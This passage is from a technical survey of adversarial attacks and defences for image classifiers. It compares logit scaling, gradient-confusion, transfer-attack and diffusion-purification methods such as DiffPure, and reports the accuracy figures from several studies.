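Here $f(x)_i$ is again the logit of class $i$. The ratio contains no randomness, needs only one query, and reaches zero exactly when the logit of class $j$ equals that of the true class $y$. In the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the attacker sees the scaled logits and can compute the ratio directly. If the model returned probabilities instead, their logarithms would give the same ratio, unless $m$ were so large that the computer rounded the small probabilities to zero. The protection would then come from lost precision, as it did in defensive distillation. The adaptive tests only averaged the outputs, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who uses this ratio.

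### Gradient confusion

Averaging works because random errors cancel. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives every image a fixed, misleading set of probabilities instead of adding random errors. The defence computes the true gradient of the attacker's loss, then looks for a nearby set of probabilities that would imply a gradient pointing in a different direction. It keeps the top label unchanged and adds about 15% to the running time.

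The defence cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. In the same test, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time against logit scaling and 80.5% against input noise. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the defence cut the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an earlier deterministic defence called AAA cut it to 26.7%.

For ten ImageNet pictures, the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker would infer ranged from about 25° to 84°, with many near 50°. A small step along the inferred gradient still lowers the true loss whenever the angle is below 90°. At 50°, it does so 64% as fast as a perfectly aimed step, and a random probe gives the wrong result about 28% of the time, similar to the error rate caused by noise as large as the probe. That should slow an attack rather than stop it. But on CIFAR-10 the successful attacks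 needed only 11 queries on average, so attacks either worked almost at once or not at all. The search may be getting trapped at false minima in the altered scores.

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The first averaged ten repeats of each query and succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack. The lower rate is unsurprising, because a deterministic model gives the same answer every time, so nine of the ten queries are wasted. The second attack, Pendulum, reverses direction whenever the search stops making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues had designed it against AAA, a defence that bends the attacker's loss into a wave, and it raised Square Attack's success against AAA from 46% to 81%. Against gradient confusion it reached 30.1%, also below the ordinary attack. Neither result shows how the defence would fare against an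 attack designed for it, or against 10,000 queries.

The altered scores are also less useful to honest users. The probabilities changed by 0.58 in total on average, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.11 for input noise. (The intended limit was 0.5, which the defence probably exceeds when it rescales the probabilities to sum to one.)

Logit scaling and gradient confusion both preserve the label, so neither hinders a label-only attack. Byun and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, on an undefended ImageNet network, and it succeeded on 88% of images with 10,000 queries. Access to scores reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but an attacker who can make enough queries doesn't need scores.

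### Attacks made on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids queries by making the adversarial example on another network, called the surrogate, as in the transfers between distilled networks. Noise can therefore stop the attack only by undoing the finished example, not by spoiling comparisons between queries. On a flat boundary, noise of $\sigma=0.02$ rarely restores the label of an example more than 0.05 past the boundary in L2. The usual L-infinity limit for transfer attacks, 16/255, allows an L2 distortion of up to 24 on a 224 × 224 picture.

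Byun and colleagues didn't expect small noise to stop hybrid attacks such as Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from surrogate models to choose its probes. In their ImageNet tests, Subspace Attack succeeded within 20,000 queries on every image without a defence, on 61% with noise of 0.01, and on 74% with random resizing and padding. The success rate against noise was the same at 5,000 queries as at 20,000, so most of the successes probably came from the surrogates' gradients. Combining noise with adversarial training reduced the rate to 42%, or 16% after excluding images that the defended network misclassified before the attack.

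Transfer attacks often fail because the adversarial example depends on peculiarities of the surrogate. Many newer methods therefore look for a flat region of high loss, where the surrogate is wrong about both the altered image and the images close to it. Attackers hope that a somewhat different network will be wrong there too.

The simplest method, from Wu and colleagues, averages gradients over noisy copies, which raises the average loss over the neighbourhood. Reverse adversarial perturbation (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*) instead optimises for the worst case within an L-infinity distance of $r$.

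Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Starting from the current image, take several gradient steps that help the classifier, staying within $r$ in every pixel value. The total displacement is $n$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the displaced image.
3. Use that gradient to update the original, undisplaced image, and return it to the distortion limit.
4. Discard $n$ and begin the next step.

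The method does slightly worse than its baseline at first, when the image barely fools the surrogate, so a variant runs 100 ordinary steps before adding the displacement. With $r=16/255$, each later step needs eight extra gradients. A run of 400 steps therefore uses about seven times as many gradients as the plain attack.

In most of Qin and colleagues' tests, $r$ equalled the distortion limit $\varepsilon$. The neighbourhood then includes the clean image, because $n=-\delta$ cancels the perturbation. If the surrogate classifies the clean image correctly, no perturbation can make the whole neighbourhood adversarial. The method must therefore succeed because its short inner search finds nearby weak points without reaching the clean image. Plots of the loss along random directions showed flatter surroundings than ordinary attacks produce, but random directions are a much easier test than the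 worst case.

Qin and colleagues report that the method improved targeted attacks on Google's Cloud Vision service by 22% over their baseline. The defences they list include adversarial training, denoising and an input transformation, but not random noise added to each input. They had also left transfer attacks to future work in their 2021 study of input noise. The hybrid attack is therefore the test here that comes closest to measuring transfer against small noise, but it did not search for flat regions.

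### Whether flatness makes attacks transfer

Flat-region attacks often transfer better than plain ones, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists flatness among the proposed explanations for transfer and notes that the results conflict.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives the best theoretical support for the claim that flatness on the surrogate improves transfer, provided the difference between surrogate and target is kept under control. Otherwise, an example in a flat region of the surrogate can land in a sharp region of the target. The paper's attack therefore looks for examples that lie in flat regions of several different surrogates at once, and it transferred better than a version that used reverse perturbation on the same surrogates.

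Other work questions how attackers measure flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) objects that earlier methods rely too heavily on the single sharpest nearby point. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that examples can still overfit the surrogate in a region that appears flat. The loss is also flat where the classifier is confidently right, so flatness alone does not help an attacker. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), the loss must also stay high, and it is difficult to achieve both.

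An adversarial example may sit in a flat region partly because it lies far inside the wrong class. The network also misclassifies the inputs around such an example, and the example would survive a modest shift of the boundary from one network to another. Carlini and Wagner transferred examples to a distilled network by giving the target class a large lead, without searching for flatness. A fair test of flatness would compare flat and sharp examples with the same distortion and lead on the surrogate.

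Comparisons between transfer attacks are also hard to trust. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found no standard benchmark for them and proposed one. Researchers often resize the image randomly during the attack to stop examples from overfitting the surrogate, but *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that this improves transfer in some cases and harms it in others. A defence evaluation that includes this resizing in the attack by default can therefore underestimate the attack.

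## Adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model

Strong noise can mask an adversarial perturbation, but it usually makes the image hard to classify too. To avoid this, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, added noise, removed it with a diffusion model, and then classified the image. They reported that their defence, DiffPure, classified 70.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Later attacks with better gradients reduced this to about 46%, and allowing the attacker ten tries reduced it to about 23%. Adversarially trained networks achieve roughly 63–67% under the same distortion limit.

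### Cleaning an image

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model in three steps:

1. Mix the input $x$ with fresh noise $\eta$, whose values have a standard deviation of 1, to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$. The chosen time step $t^*$ sets $\alpha$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. Each step removes a little of the noise that the model detects and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
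3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*=0.1$, or 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, this is equivalent to Gaussian noise with $\sigma\approx0.17$ on the 0–1 pixel scale. That is about 15 times as strong as the noise in Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 vote, yet DiffPure's classifier got 89.0% of clean images right. The diffusion model replaces the noise with plausible detail before the image reaches the classifier.

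A small $t^*$ leaves more of the perturbation in place, while a large one destroys the features that identify the object. As $t^*$ rose, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks, where accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 200 steps.

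Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but their theorem doesn't give the remaining distance at $t^*=0.1$. A perturbation that uses the full limit of 8/255 on every pixel value has an L2 norm ten times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. The noise makes the perturbation hard to see but doesn't erase it, so the defence depends on how the diffusion model treats what remains.

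Their second theorem bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it can't show that cleaning brings an image closer to the original. Liu and Wei, whose study of diffusion models first appeared in May 2025, found that cleaning moves images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after it. The diffusion model seems to produce a similar picture with different fine detail rather than recover the original.

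### Better gradients

An attacker with full knowledge of DiffPure has to backpropagate through 100 runs of a large network, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

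Lee and Kim instead cleaned the image in 20 longer steps during the attack, few enough to backpropagate through directly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the gradient of the full 100-step defence using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. The table shows accuracy as a share of all 512 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

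| Test | Classifier | Attack | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 20 draws per step | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws each | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws each | Through 20 longer steps | 46.8% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws each | Through 20 longer steps | 51.1% |
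| 2024 | Apparently WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws each | Full defence | 45.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in how the attacker computed the gradient, and this difference lowered accuracy by 28 points. The gradient approximation has to be fairly good, since accuracy was 62.9% when Lee and Kim used only four long steps. The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.6% with the same gradients as in the third row.

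Going from 20 longer steps to the full defence lowered accuracy by another five points. Li and colleagues then doubled the number of draws and, separately, the number of steps, but neither made a clear difference. In this test, 20 draws were apparently enough for PGD to do about as well as it could.

Exact gradients also made the randomness look less useful. When Nie and colleagues switched to a sampler that adds no fresh noise during cleaning, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, which they attributed mainly to the lost randomness. Under Li and colleagues' attack, the random sampler scored 45.8% and the non-random one 41.2%, so most of the earlier gap probably came from testing the random sampler with poor gradients.

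A related defence, GDMP, steers the cleaned image towards the input to preserve its content. Its accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA, which ignores the purifier when computing gradients. When Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning, accuracy was only 24.1%, compared with 38.4% without steering. Steering evidently preserved the perturbation as well as the content.

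### Ten tries instead of one

All these tests cleaned and classified the finished adversarial image once. A single result can't show whether the image fools the defence in 10% or 90% of noise draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) therefore scored ten cleaned copies at each step. They reported the average accuracy and the share of images that the defence classified correctly all ten times.

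They also argued that averaging gradients can fail against diffusion models, as it did against Pinot and colleagues' mixture, because different cleaned copies may need different perturbations. Their attack estimates which copies a shared perturbation could make the classifier mislabel, and gives those copies more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and works backwards through only one of the ten cleaning runs.

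Their tests used CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255, ten draws per step and 150 steps divided among three restarts.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average accuracy | Right on all ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

The top row shows that the defence's own noise causes at least one error in ten tries on nearly a quarter of clean images. The attack causes the rest of the drop to 22.7%.

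DiffHammer's advantage over averaging is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues had already reached 45.8% with ordinary averaged PGD, using more steps per run and twice as many draws. That is three points above DiffHammer's 42.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 512 images.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also doubt that specialised attacks are necessary. They found errors in earlier checkpointing code, including DiffHammer's. In some cases, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They also processed many draws in parallel, which made it practical to use up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. Using better gradients and scoring several cleaned copies of each image, they report robustness below 17.19%. In their tests, attacks were less effective with the extra techniques from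 DiffHammer and from *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers.

Kassis and colleagues also prove that following the gradient through the whole defence makes the attack act on the diffusion model as well as the classifier. This is a good reason not to assume that cleaned images are always natural. But the proof doesn't show how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

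A majority vote over cleaned copies restored some robustness in tests, but smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which change many neighbouring pixels together, then defeated the vote. Like the changes made by the Shadow Attack, these perturbations survive pixel-by-pixel noise better than fine detail does. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier, reports that the low-frequency attack cut a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 with 20 draws. The attack limits a measure of visible difference rather than L-infinity distortion, so this result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255.

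### What remains when the noise is fixed

Liu and Wei fixed every random draw in the purifier and let the attacker use the same draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD with random noise, 59.3% under averaged PGD, and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so exact gradients might lower both figures.

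Liu and Wei's 59.3% accuracy is well above the 45.8% that Li and colleagues found, which suggests that Liu and Wei's averaged attack was weak. Keeping the noise secret therefore probably adds closer to 22 points of accuracy than 36. That benefit disappears if the attacker can keep trying. With ten tries and no knowledge of the noise, DiffHammer left accuracy at 22.7%, about the same as when Liu and Wei's attacker knew the noise, although the two studies used different set-ups.

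Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With the noise fixed, cleaning brings two slightly different inputs much closer together. The table shows how much of a small random perturbation's length remains after cleaning, and the accuracy under attack with fixed noise. The random sampler adds noise during cleaning, unlike the deterministic one.

| Time step, out of 1,000 | Random sampler, length kept | Accuracy | Deterministic sampler, length kept | Accuracy |
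|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% | 28% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% | 24% | 15.6% |

Accuracy was higher when compression was stronger, across samplers and time steps, so cleaning offers some protection even when the attacker knows every random draw. But compression of random perturbations is only a guide to what happens under attack. According to Liu and Wei's theory, the diffusion model shrinks changes that look unnatural but largely preserves those that turn one natural image into another, which an attacker can look for.

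They also found that perturbations made for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best perturbation for one fixed draw to 0.17. They conclude that an averaged attack works like a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against some draws and the defender uses another.

### More noise or no randomness

Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from this work. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise both before and during cleaning. It also repeatedly corrects the picture to keep its distance from the input between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit preserves the content so that the picture stays recognisable. The lower limit is there because an attacked image usually lies close to other images with the wrong label. GDMP's poor results support this reasoning, since staying too close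 to the input weakened that defence.

NADD reaches 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, reportedly 2.1 points above the previous best. It cleans an image in 1.08 seconds on one H100 graphics card, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-stage purifier.

The method is clearly faster, but its gain in accuracy is less certain. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, AutoAttack was 17 points weaker than PGD against DiffPure. The previous best of about 42.2% also matches Lee and Kim's ImageNet result, obtained with PGD. If that is where it came from, the two-point gain compares results from different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues say their method doesn't rely on hiding gradients, but they also suggest extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which is hard to distinguish from hiding gradients. A longer PGD attack averaged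 over many draws would be a better test.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, remove the randomness. They look for an image near the input that a denoiser reconstructs well after noise is added. Such images tend to lie near peaks in the distribution of natural images, where classifiers are usually more accurate. With $R(x)$ as the average reconstruction error, the cleaned image solves

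$$\min_{x}\;\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho}R(x+e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x_{\text{adv}}\rVert_2\le r,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the possibly attacked input. The inner maximum makes the search prefer a flat region, in which every nearby image also has a low error. This helps the defence avoid narrow dips in $R$ caused by flaws in the trained denoiser. Transfer attacks that search for flat regions of high loss use a similar objective to make adversarial examples, so here the defender has adopted the attacker's method.

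The average in $R$ uses noise samples that the defender draws once and keeps, and the tests assume that the attacker knows these samples. The attacker therefore does not need to average gradients and does not benefit from resubmitting the same image. Hoang and colleagues report large gains over earlier purifiers in this setting.

Holding the noise fixed doesn't solve the problem that distorted DiffPure's first results. An attack on PurSAMERE has to compute gradients through one optimisation nested inside another, and a poor approximation could again make the defence look stronger than it is. Hoang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the search finds a local peak as the noise level approaches zero, but that peak could belong to the wrong class. PurSAMERE's test conditions are still more informative than NADD's because they rule out protection that comes only from keeping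 the noise secret.

### One attack against many purifiers

An attacker may not need to know which purifier a defender uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) made adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier using PGD averaged over its noise. They tested the examples on eight other purifiers, including blurring filters, JPEG compression, DiffPure and newer diffusion methods. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The tests included only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

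All the purifiers passed their output to the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so this was a grey-box test. The shared classifier can't fully explain the result, because examples made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. The average also includes simple filters, which are probably easier to defeat than diffusion models.

These results are consistent with the low correlations that Liu and Wei found. The best perturbations for two noise draws can point in very different directions while a third perturbation, found by averaging, works reasonably well against both. Switching between purifiers at random would then add little protection, and an attacker could prepare an image on a purifier that takes little compute to differentiate and use it against one that takes more.

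### The cost, and the alternative

Averaged attacks work against diffusion purifiers, but they take a lot of computation. Under Li and colleagues' attack, DiffPure misclassified about half of the images it had classified correctly before. Lee and Kim estimated that one experiment with 200 steps, 20 draws and 30 runs of the diffusion network per draw would take nearly ten days on an A100 graphics card. If this covers their usual 512 images, it comes to about 28 minutes per image. DiffHammer got most of the way to its best result in only about 20 steps.

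Lee and Kim also compared purifiers with adversarially trained networks of similar size. The next table gives accuracy under attack, using the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results where Lee and Kim ran both. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and limit | Best adversarially trained network | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's eight-stage purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
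| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 60.9% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training is clearly ahead in the first two rows. The purifiers look better in the last two, but their figures are probably too high. The ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Under the L2 limit, Wang, Fu and colleagues later cut DiffPure's average accuracy to 74.5%, even though they used a larger classifier.

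Purifiers don't depend on knowing the type of attack in advance, an advantage that these comparisons leave out. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels instead of changing their values, while DiffPure scored 55.0%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the DiffPure figure predates the better gradients.

Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained network doesn't seem to help. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made such a network more robust, but when Lee and Kim repeated the test with PGD, the purifier lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Wang, Fu and colleagues found a similar loss for another network, from 60.0% to about 52% on a single try and 35% over ten tries.
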